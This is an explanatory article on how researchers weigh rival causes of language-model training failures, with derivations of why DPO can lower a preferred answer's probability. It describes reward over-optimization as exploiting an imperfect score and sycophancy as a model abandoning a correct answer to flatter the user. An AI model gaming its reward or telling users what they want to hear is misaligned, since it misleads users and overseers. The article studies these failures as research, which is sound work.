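# How researchers choose between rival explanations of a training failure in language models

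## Four training failures and what would explain them

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant by training it in stages, and the later stages have unwanted side effects. The assistant may flatter its users, write longer answers than necessary, or score higher and higher with an automatic judge while people like its answers less. Researchers have proposed several causes for each side effect, including the people who rated the answers, the formula that training minimizes, the internal workings of the network, and the test that revealed the problem. The suspected cause determines the fix. Developers who blame the raters will collect new ratings, for example, but will keep the existing ones and rewrite the formula if they think that is the cause.

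Reward over-optimization, likelihood displacement, sycophancy and length bias are four training failures with enough rival explanations that choosing between them is hard. All four concern what happens after a model has learned to predict text, so this section begins with the order of the training stages.

### From predicting text to following preferences

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

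$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

At each position, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and then compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A closer match gives the token a higher probability. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so researchers mostly work with their logarithms, which can be added instead.

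In the first and longest stage, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it does not reliably answer questions and may well continue a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a base model the habit of answering prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard method, which OpenAI applied to its base model GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

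People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, so the next stage uses comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair has a preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("losing"). The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed the label on many pairs.

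A reward model turns these pairs into a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points about 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would change no prediction at all, a fact that becomes useful below. Training the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, means minimizing

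$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and trained reward models on the choices of some groups. The models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other contractors' choices with 69.6%. That is respectable given how often people disagree, but a model's score can still often differ from a person's judgement.

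Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to score highly. In this setting researchers call the model under training the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically PPO, proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

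Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model where training began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the weight on that penalty. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, an answer loses one point of reward when its log-probability is 20 higher than under the reference model, as happens when each token of a hundred-token answer becomes about 22% more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty in 2022 to limit over-optimization of the reward model, so this one of the four failures was already known by then.

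Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

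$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. It cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields a loss for the policy itself:

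$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\beta$ has the same meaning in both formulas, but it restrains training differently. RLHF applies the penalty to every answer the policy writes during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimum and is not enforced during the training that leads there. Basic DPO also trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF has the policy write new answers throughout.

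Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, is like RLHF on that last point. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and either a reward model or a program that checks the result scores each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers that of the rest, so whether an answer becomes more likely depends on the other answers' scores as well as its own.

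### The four failures

In reward over-optimization, the score being optimized (the proxy reward) keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Experimenters use a stand-in for true quality, which they call the gold reward. Suppose a team trains a model to summarize news, using a reward model to score its summaries. For the first thousand steps, the score and readers' ratings rise together. Over the next few thousand, the score keeps rising, but readers start to prefer summaries from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

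Likelihood displacement is odder. Preference training is supposed to make preferred answers more probable, and sometimes it makes them less probable while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave it its name and a formal definition: the loss has gone down between the start and the end of training, and yet, on average over the $N$ pairs in the data,

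$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln \pi_{\mathrm{end}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{N}\sum \ln \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The DPO loss can fall even as both answers in a pair become less likely. Suppose both begin at 10%, and training leaves the preferred one at 5% and the rejected one at 1%. The preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers. The harm depends on what those other answers are. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if they are as good as the preferred answer and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their standard example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

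Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a model correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologizes and agrees when the user objects that it is Sydney. Wang and colleagues distinguish a shallow form, in which the model uses stock phrases of agreement, from a deeper one, in which it builds an argument to suit the user's opinion and leaves out the evidence against it. The deeper form is harder to spot because every sentence in the answer can be true.

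Length bias occurs when training or evaluation favours longer answers more than their quality warrants. For example, a model asked for the boiling point of water at sea level might restate the question, give the figure, list some factors that affect boiling and close with a summary. Hard questions often need long answers, so length alone is not a fault. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines verbosity as longer answers without a matching improvement in quality. Measuring length bias therefore requires some measure of quality, and the judge who supplies it may also be biased towards long answers.

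The four failures overlap. Wang and colleagues regard wordiness and flattery as two ways of exploiting an imperfect score, and over-optimization as the sum of such exploits. Likelihood displacement fits this account less well because it is defined only in terms of probabilities and the loss. A case can meet that definition even if every preference label is correct.

### The candidates

The table sorts the main candidate causes by where they arise in the training process. Listing a cause means only that it remains possible.

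| Failure | Place | Candidate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimization | Data | The pairs are too few or too inconsistent to pin down what people want |
| | Reward model | Its scores go wrong on answers unlike those in its training data |
| | Loss function | $\beta$ is too small to keep the policy where the scores are reliable |
| | Optimizer | Training runs too long, or searches too hard for high scores |
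| | Measurement | The gold reward is itself an imperfect guide to quality |
| Likelihood displacement | Data | Preferred and rejected answers are too similar |
| | Data | Many examples, or answers of many tokens, interfere with one another |
| | Earlier training | The SFT stage prepares the fall |
| | Loss function | The DPO gradient pushes rejected answers down harder than it pulls preferred ones up |
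| | Model internals | The network lacks the capacity to treat the two answers differently |
| | Model internals | The two answers have overlapping internal vectors, so lowering one drags down the other |
| Sycophancy | Data | Raters favour answers that agree with them |
| | Reward model | It treats agreement as a sign of quality |
| | Optimizer | Reinforcement learning magnifies a slight lean towards agreement |
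| | Earlier training | The base model has already absorbed the habit from human text |
| | Model internals | A more capable network infers the user's opinion better and can mirror it |
| | Measurement | The test counts reasonable deference as flattery |
| Length bias | Data | Raters take length as a sign of thoroughness |
| | Reward model | It uses length as a shortcut for quality |
| | Loss function | DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, which can favour longer answers |
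| | Optimizer | Extra words are the cheapest way to raise the score |
| | Measurement | The judge or benchmark prefers the longer answer |

Surveys tend to shorten such lists of causes. Raheja and Pochhi assign one cause to each failure in their summary table, where they attribute likelihood displacement to an asymmetry in the DPO gradient. In the survey's introduction, they attribute it to the limits of training on a fixed dataset. These may be conflicting explanations or two parts of the same one. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone, and most disputes over these failures contain the same ambiguity.

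### What a causal explanation commits its author to

Machine-learning researchers often reserve the word "mechanistic" for studies that look inside a network, but philosophers of science use it more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a mechanism as accounting for the behaviour of a whole, or the end state of a process, by the organization and activities of its parts. A researcher who offers a mechanistic explanation of a training failure claims that a causal chain runs from something in the training process to the unwanted behaviour, and must also say what would happen if someone changed a link in that chain.

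That obligation is the core of the interventionist account of causation. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, illustrates it with a barometer. The barometer's reading reliably falls before a storm, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm, because falling air pressure causes both. If an outside process, such as a random number generator, set the needle instead, its position would no longer correlate with storms. A relationship is causal if it survives at least some interventions of this kind.

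*Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets four strict conditions on an intervention. The intervention must take full control of the suspected cause, influence the effect only through that cause, share no cause with the effect, and leave the effect's other causes unchanged. The second condition matters in drug trials, where a patient given a pill may recover simply because they expect to.

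An experiment on training can easily change more than the cause it is meant to test. For example, a team might suspect that raters' preference for long answers made a model wordy. The team discards every pair of answers in which the longer one won, retrains, and gets a model that writes shorter answers. But this also shrinks the dataset and probably removes many hard questions, where a long answer deserved to win. Either change could affect answer length by itself. A cleaner test would edit the answers in each pair to equal length while keeping their content, or at least compare the retrained model with one trained after removing the same number of pairs on the same topics.

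A milder case comes from Ivison and colleagues, who lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 for their larger reward models because those runs benefited from a weaker penalty. This was sensible engineering, but comparisons between their runs with small and large reward models now reflect changes in both reward model size and $\beta$.

For Woodward, a causal relationship has to hold under some interventions but may fail under others. For example, friction on a sliding block rises with the force pressing the block to the surface. This relationship fails once the surface is greased, but it was still causal before then. Similarly, if a cause of length bias shows up in a model with one billion parameters and disappears at seventy billion, the finding about the small model still stands, but it holds over a narrower range.

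Woodward also requires that the parts of a mechanism be separately changeable, at least in principle. Grease, for example, changes the friction on the block without changing gravity. The large components of a training pipeline meet this requirement fairly well, since a team can replace the reward model and keep the same prompts. It is much less clear whether the parts that researchers identify inside a network meet it. Woodward raises the same doubt about psychologists' box diagrams, which seldom come with evidence that anything could change one box without changing the others.

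### Rival explanations and links of one chain

Woodward's biological example has two explanations that really compete. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that a repressor protein normally blocks the enzyme genes and that a product of lactose disables the repressor. A rival explanation would be that lactose switches the genes on directly. Both fit the observation that the enzymes appear along with lactose, but they make different predictions about bacteria whose repressor gene is broken. Jacob and Monod's model predicts that these bacteria make the enzymes all the time, which they do, while the rival predicts that they make none until lactose arrives.

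The biophysicist John Platt admired Jacob and Monod for this style of reasoning and wanted everyone to copy it. *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) reduces it to a routine in which a researcher lists the alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt recommended asking of every new theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?", and of every new experiment, which hypothesis it disproves. He took the insistence on several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had noticed that a researcher with only one theory grows fond of it and begins to distort the facts to fit it.

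*Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* reports severe objections to the history and philosophy in Platt's essay and to its idealized picture of a few favoured sciences. For training failures, the main difficulty is that Platt's logical tree works best when the branches exclude each other, and many entries in the table above do not. Length bias, for example, can come from a chain of causes. Raters mistake length for thoroughness, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The policy then grows wordy during optimization because adding words is the easiest way to raise the score. Three papers can attribute the bias to the raters, the reward model and the optimizer respectively, and all can be right because each describes one link in the chain.

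Explanations can also be compatible because they work at different levels. Razin and colleagues explain likelihood displacement through the model's internal vectors, while Raheja and Pochhi point to the gradient of the loss. A gradient has to act through the network's vectors, so these could be descriptions of one process at different levels of detail. The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed a test for such cases. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes it, a component belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour if it is part of the whole and if changing either one changes the other. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts. This is a fair objection to the test as worded, but the practical lesson still holds. Finding a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies flattery doesn't rule out the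 raters as a cause, because their ratings may have produced the pattern.

One way to tell whether two explanations compete is to compare what they predict for the same intervention. Suppose two accounts, listed in the same row of the table, both blame the reward model for length bias. The first is that the model learned to reward length from unbalanced data, and the second is that it would come to do so even with balanced data, because length is such an easy feature to learn. Balancing the training pairs for length should remove the bias if the first account is right, but not if the second is.

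### Can cause it, is needed for it, accounts for most of it

Many disputes continue after the experiments are done because "X causes the failure" can mean three things: that X can produce the failure, that the failure does not occur without X, or that X is responsible for most of the failure in models as developers actually train them. Each claim needs its own experiment, but researchers often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

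Researchers show that something can cause a failure by adding it to an otherwise clean set-up and watching the failure appear. Small artificial experiments work well for this, but they are little help in estimating how often the same thing happens in a commercial training run.

Researchers can test whether a factor is necessary for a failure by removing it. If the failure persists, the factor wasn't necessary, at least in that setting. Razin and colleagues applied this test to earlier explanations of likelihood displacement, some of which blamed interactions among many training examples or among many tokens in an answer. They trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the displacement still occurred. Neither factor is therefore necessary, though either may still make the displacement worse.

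Removing a real cause may also leave the failure unchanged. Some genetic traits have a backup. One group of genes produces the trait, and if it fails, a second group that was silent takes over. Disabling the first group then has no visible effect, although that group alone had been producing the trait. *Causation and Manipulability* proposes holding the second group inactive and then varying the first. The equivalent for training is to remove suspected causes together as well as one at a time. If both the reward model and the SFT data encourage long answers, a team that fixes only one of them may see little change and wrongly conclude that it wasn't a cause. Two effects of a single change can also cancel. A new reward model might reward length less but also lead the team to choose a smaller $\beta$, leaving the length of answers unchanged.

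Claims about which cause accounts for the largest share of a failure are the hardest to make precise. Suppose preference training lengthens answers by 100 tokens. Without cause A the increase would be 40 tokens, without cause B it would be 50, and without either it would be zero. Removing A from the full recipe eliminates 60% of the effect and removing B eliminates 50%, which adds up to 110%. But adding A to a recipe with neither cause produces an increase of 50 tokens, or half the effect. The two causes reinforce each other, so the share of each depends on whether the other is present. A claim that one factor explains most of a failure is incomplete unless it specifies the recipe in which the share was measured.

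Platt had little patience for such measurements. He thought most great questions in science were qualitative, and he trusted ruling out a hypothesis more than fitting a curve. His approach works well for testing whether a cause is possible or needed, but a developer with a limited budget can't use it to find out which repair will help most. In the long argument over where sycophancy begins, people confuse whether a cause is needed with how much it contributes. A base model that already flatters its users would show that preference training isn't needed for sycophancy, but preference training could still cause most of the flattery in finished assistants.

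## Mathematical derivations: why a preferred answer can lose probability

The reference model's probabilities stay constant during training, so DPO's loss depends on the policy only through the gap between two log-probabilities, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as in the previous section's example.

This allows likelihood displacement but doesn't explain why it happens, since many other updates would widen the gap by raising the preferred answer's probability. The derivations below show which update gradient descent makes and under what conditions that update lowers the preferred answer's probability.

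### Gradients that overlap

The gradient of a log-probability is a vector with one entry for each parameter of the model. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients for the preferred and the rejected answer. One step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and a factor that shrinks as the gap widens. A small change in the parameters alters a log-probability by roughly the inner product of its gradient with that change (multiply matching entries and add up the results). Hence

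$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_+\|^2 - g_+\!\cdot g_-\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x) \approx C\left(g_+\!\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\right)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap grows by $C\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ is larger than $\|g_+\|^2$. Both answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of one also changes the probability of the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this mutual dependence "gradient entanglement" in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

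For example, a model with two parameters might have $g_+ = (1,0)$ and $g_- = (2,1)$. The inner product is 2, $\|g_+\|^2$ is 1 and $\|g_-\|^2$ is 5. In units of $C$, the log-probability of the preferred answer therefore changes by $1-2=-1$ and that of the rejected answer by $2-5=-3$. Both fall, but the gap between them widens by 2.

Even when the gradients are similar, the preferred answer can lose probability only if $g_-$ is longer than $g_+$, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If $g_+$ is longer, a large overlap makes the rejected answer rise instead, which is a problem when training a model to stop giving dangerous answers. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice. The difference in length also explains the asymmetry in the DPO gradient that Raheja and Pochhi blamed for the failure. DPO multiplies $g_+$ and $g_-$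 by the same factor, so an imbalance between the pushes on the two log-probabilities has to come from the gradients themselves.

Some developers add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which puts extra weight on the preferred answer. If that answer has weight $d_w$ and the rejected one $d_l$, the preferred answer's log-probability rises as long as $g_+\!\cdot g_- < (d_w/d_l)\|g_+\|^2$. However, too much extra weight can raise the rejected answer's log-probability too. In the two-parameter example, weights of 3 and 1 change the preferred answer's log-probability by $3-2=+1$ and the rejected answer's by $6-5=+1$, so the gap between them no longer widens. In this example, only a ratio $d_w/d_l$ between 2 and 2.5 raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one.

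Yuan and colleagues attribute the overlap between the gradients of two competing answers to the words the answers share. The argument depends on how models compute probabilities. A model gives each token a score, called the logit, which is the inner product of the hidden state with the token's stored vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If $p$ is the list of these probabilities and $e_a$ is a list with 1 for token $a$ and 0 for every other token, then the gradient of $\log p_a$ with respect to the logits is $e_a - p$.

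Suppose two answers differ only in one word near the beginning, as in "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". At each later position, training pushes the same token $a$ up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities in the preferred and rejected answers, and let $e_a$ be the one-hot vector for $a$. If both pushes act on the same logits, they add up to $(e_a - p) - (e_a - q) = q - p$. The $e_a$ terms cancel, and the remaining update moves the preferred answer's probabilities towards the rejected answer's.

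Whether this lowers the probability of the whole preferred answer depends on the token probabilities and the number of shared tokens. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the shared token has probability 0.9 after the preferred beginning and 0.7 after the rejected one, its log-probability in the preferred answer falls by 0.04 per unit step. The token that differs gains 1 if both versions were equally likely at first, so the whole answer loses probability only when more than 25 shared tokens follow. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, each shared token loses 0.18, and six are enough. Yuan and colleagues assume throughout that the shared token is more likely after the preferred beginning. If it were more likely after the rejected one, the shared tokens would gain probability.

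### Token vectors and moving hidden states

When each answer is a single token, shared words can't explain why the preferred answer loses probability, so Razin and colleagues look at the model's internal vectors. A real model computes its hidden states through many layers of shared weights, which makes them hard to analyse. They therefore use the unconstrained features model, which treats every hidden state as a free parameter that training adjusts directly. The only other trainable parameters are the token vectors. The derivation also uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

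Write $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, $h$ for the hidden state after the prompt, and $\bar W$ for the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Up to a positive factor, the preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

$$(W_+ - \bar W)\cdot(W_+ - W_-) \;+\; (1 - \pi_+ + \pi_-)\,\|h\|^2$$

This is a compact form of their first theorem. The second term is never negative, so any fall in the preferred token's probability must come from the first term, which is the effect of moving the hidden state. Expanding this term shows two influences that push the probability down: a large inner product between $W_+$ and $W_-$, and other likely tokens whose vectors point in the direction $W_+ - W_-$.

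An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how strong this effect can be. The token vectors are $(10,10)$ for "No", $(20,10)$ for "Never" and $(-10,0)$ for "Yes", and the hidden state is $(-0.289,\ 0.867)$. The logits are then 5.78, 2.89 and 2.89, so "No" has a probability of 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each. Developers now train the model to prefer "No" over "Never".

The average vector $\bar W$ is $(9.5,\ 9.5)$, so $W_+ - \bar W$ is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The difference $W_+ - W_-$ is $(-10,0)$. Their inner product is −5, and the second term adds only $0.15 \times 0.835 \approx 0.125$. The same calculation for the other tokens gives these rates of change in log-probability at the start of training:

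| Token | Probability | From moving the hidden state | From moving the token vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.90 | −5.0 | +0.1 | −4.9 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | −105.0 | −1.5 | −106.5 |
| Yes | 0.05 | +195.0 | −0.7 | +194 |

A step of size 0.001 lowers the probability of "No" from 90% to 89.4% and of "Never" from 5% to 4.5%, and raises the probability of "Yes" from 5% to 6.1%. The loss falls because "Never" lost proportionally more than "No", but only "Yes", which means the opposite of both, became more likely.

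The result arises because the vectors for "No" and "Never" have the same second coordinate, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Training moves the hidden state in the direction that remains, and "Yes" lies in exactly that direction. Razin and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this for one-token answers. Among the tokens that are neither preferred nor rejected, those whose vectors align best with $W_+ - W_-$ gain the most log-probability. Token vectors tend to encode meaning linearly, so the gain can go to a word of opposite meaning.

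Changing only the rejected token reverses the outcome. If the same model is trained to prefer "No" over "Yes", then $W_+ - W_-$ becomes $(20,10)$ and the log-probability of "No" rises at a rate of about 15. The initial probability of "No" is the same in both cases, and "Never" and "Yes" start out equally likely, so the difference comes entirely from the directions of the vectors for "Never" and "Yes".

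The example also fits the formula for gradient entanglement. Counting hidden-state and token-vector entries together, $\|g_+\|^2$ is about 0.51 and $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ is about 5.39, so the difference is again −4.9. The squared length of the rejected gradient is about 112. The preferred gradient is so short because the model already gives "No" a probability of 90%, which leaves little room to raise that probability and makes it easy for the push against the rejected answer to lower it.

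### Longer answers and the CHES score

When answers contain several tokens, the change to the token vectors at one position affects the logits at every other. Razin and colleagues' third theorem adds these effects up. In addition to the terms for the first token, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by

$$-\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\; h^{+}_k\!\cdot h^{-}_{k'} \;+\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\; h^{+}_k\!\cdot h^{+}_{k'}$$

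where $h^+_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the equivalent for the rejected answer. Each coefficient compares the logit pushes at two positions. If the preferred answer has token $a$ at one position, where the model's probabilities are $p$, and the rejected answer has token $b$ at another, where they are $q$, then $\alpha^- = (e_a - p)\cdot(e_b - q)$. The coefficient is never negative when $a$ and $b$ are the same token, as in the shared words that Yuan and colleagues analysed. For different tokens it can have either sign.

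Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set all of them to one. This leaves the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. It is the inner product of the two answers' sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. If the sums are $(3,1)$ for the preferred answer and $(4,2)$ for the rejected one, the score is $14-10=+4$. If the rejected answer's sum is $(1,3)$ instead, the score is $6-10=-4$. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, so a developer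 can rank pairs before training.

When the coefficients are set to one, two one-token answers to the same prompt always have a CHES score of zero, because they have the same hidden state. The score is therefore no help in explaining the case of "No" and "Never", where the token vectors cause all of the lost probability.

The score is also sensitive to length. Razin and colleagues measured inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B on a common preference dataset, and over 99% were positive. As a rough approximation, suppose that every hidden state equals one common vector $v$. The score then becomes $|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)\,\|v\|^2$, which is positive exactly when the rejected answer is longer. They noticed this tendency and defined a second version that divides each sum by the length of its answer. Filtering data with the original score will mostly discard pairs with long rejected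 answers, which may introduce a length bias.

A further theorem, which covers training on many prompts with one-token answers, shows that interference between examples can make displacement worse. The preferred token on one prompt loses probability if another example trains the model against that token. An unrelated example can also lower its probability. Suppose that "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, while another prompt teaches the model to prefer "Sure" over "Maybe". If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, and the two prompts' hidden states point in similar directions, the second example lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt.

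### The squeezing effect

Other research examines where the lost probability goes. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), draws on earlier work with Danica Sutherland. Ren starts with the case where training only lowers an answer's probability. The analysis assumes that the hidden state stays fixed and training changes only the last layer, so in effect the logits move freely.

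One might expect such a push to lower the rejected token's logit and leave the rest alone, in which case all other tokens would gain in equal proportion. Gradient descent does something else. The push on the logits is $p - e_b$, where $b$ is the rejected token, so every other logit rises by that token's own probability. For any token $i$ other than the rejected one, the log-probability changes per unit step by

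$$\Delta\log p_i \approx p_i - \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - p_b\Big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the same for all of them. Tokens with a probability above this threshold gain, and those below it lose.

If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is preferred and the third rejected, the threshold is $0.46 - 0.1 = 0.36$. The log-probabilities change by +0.24, −0.06 and −1.26. Pushing down the rejected token also lowers the preferred token's probability, and only the most likely token gains. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

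Squeezing is worse when the rejected token was already unlikely. If the most likely token has probability 0.66, the preferred token 0.33 and the rejected token 0.01, the preferred token loses about 0.20 instead of 0.06. This case matters in practice because fixed preference datasets often contain rejected answers that the model itself would hardly ever write. Squeezing also grows as the model's predictions become more concentrated, until every token except the most likely one loses probability.

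DPO, however, pushes the preferred token up at the same time. When both tokens compete at the same position, the two pushes add up to

$$(e_a - p) - (e_b - p) = e_a - e_b$$

and the probabilities cancel. The preferred token's logit rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1, and the others stay where they are. In the example, the log-probabilities now change by −0.20, +0.80 and −1.20. The preferred token always gains, because its change is $1 - p_a + p_b$, which can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for training with a fixed hidden state, and conclude that squeezing does not fully account for likelihood displacement.

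Ren accepts that the pushes cancel but argues that this applies only where the contexts match. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts their first tokens from the same text, but after that the contexts diverge. The pushes then act on different hidden states and no longer cancel exactly.

This reply is sound in principle, but its conditions are demanding. The contexts must differ enough to prevent cancellation, yet be similar enough for a downward push in one to affect the other. The coefficients in Razin and colleagues' third theorem show how many rejected tokens it takes to lower the preferred token's probability. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both contexts, the preferred token gains 0.86 from the push at its own position. A rejected token elsewhere takes away at most 0.06 if the hidden states are nearly identical, so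 a fall would require fifteen such tokens. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gain is 1.94 and each rejected token takes away at most 0.94, so three are enough. Other tokens in the preferred answer push in the opposite direction, so the effect of a single small step depends on how many more rejected tokens there are than these.

Ren therefore relies on accumulation over many steps, in which "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". Upward pushes raise the probability of many different acceptable words, which flattens the model's predictions, while downward pushes keep adding probability to whichever word is already most likely. A small simulation with 16 tokens and random answers of equal length did end with more concentrated predictions. That supports accumulation, but more concentrated predictions don't necessarily mean that the preferred answer lost probability.

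*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the fixed-feature model and represents the rejected answer by a negative learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the squeezing account to models that process images as well as text. It attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy, because the factor that should shrink the update once the answers are well separated often doesn't shrink it enough.

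### Where the accounts agree and where they compete

The derivations differ mainly in what they allow training to change.

| | Gradient entanglement | Embedding account | Squeezing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training can change | Any parameter of the model | Token vectors and hidden states, each freely | The last layer only |
| Size of step | Small enough for a first-order approximation | Infinitely small | One step, with an informal extension to many |
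| A preferred one-token answer | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Under the downward push alone, falls only if its probability is below the threshold; rises when both pushes act |
| Main contribution | A condition for the fall | What makes the overlap large | Where the probability goes |

Gradient entanglement is close to an identity. For small steps of plain gradient descent, it holds for any model with gradients, whatever caused the preferred answer's probability to fall. This makes it reliable but rather uninformative, because saying that $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ exceeded $\|g_+\|^2$ only restates the fall in terms of gradients. The formula is still useful because it shows what every other explanation must account for, which is why the overlap was large or the preferred gradient was small.

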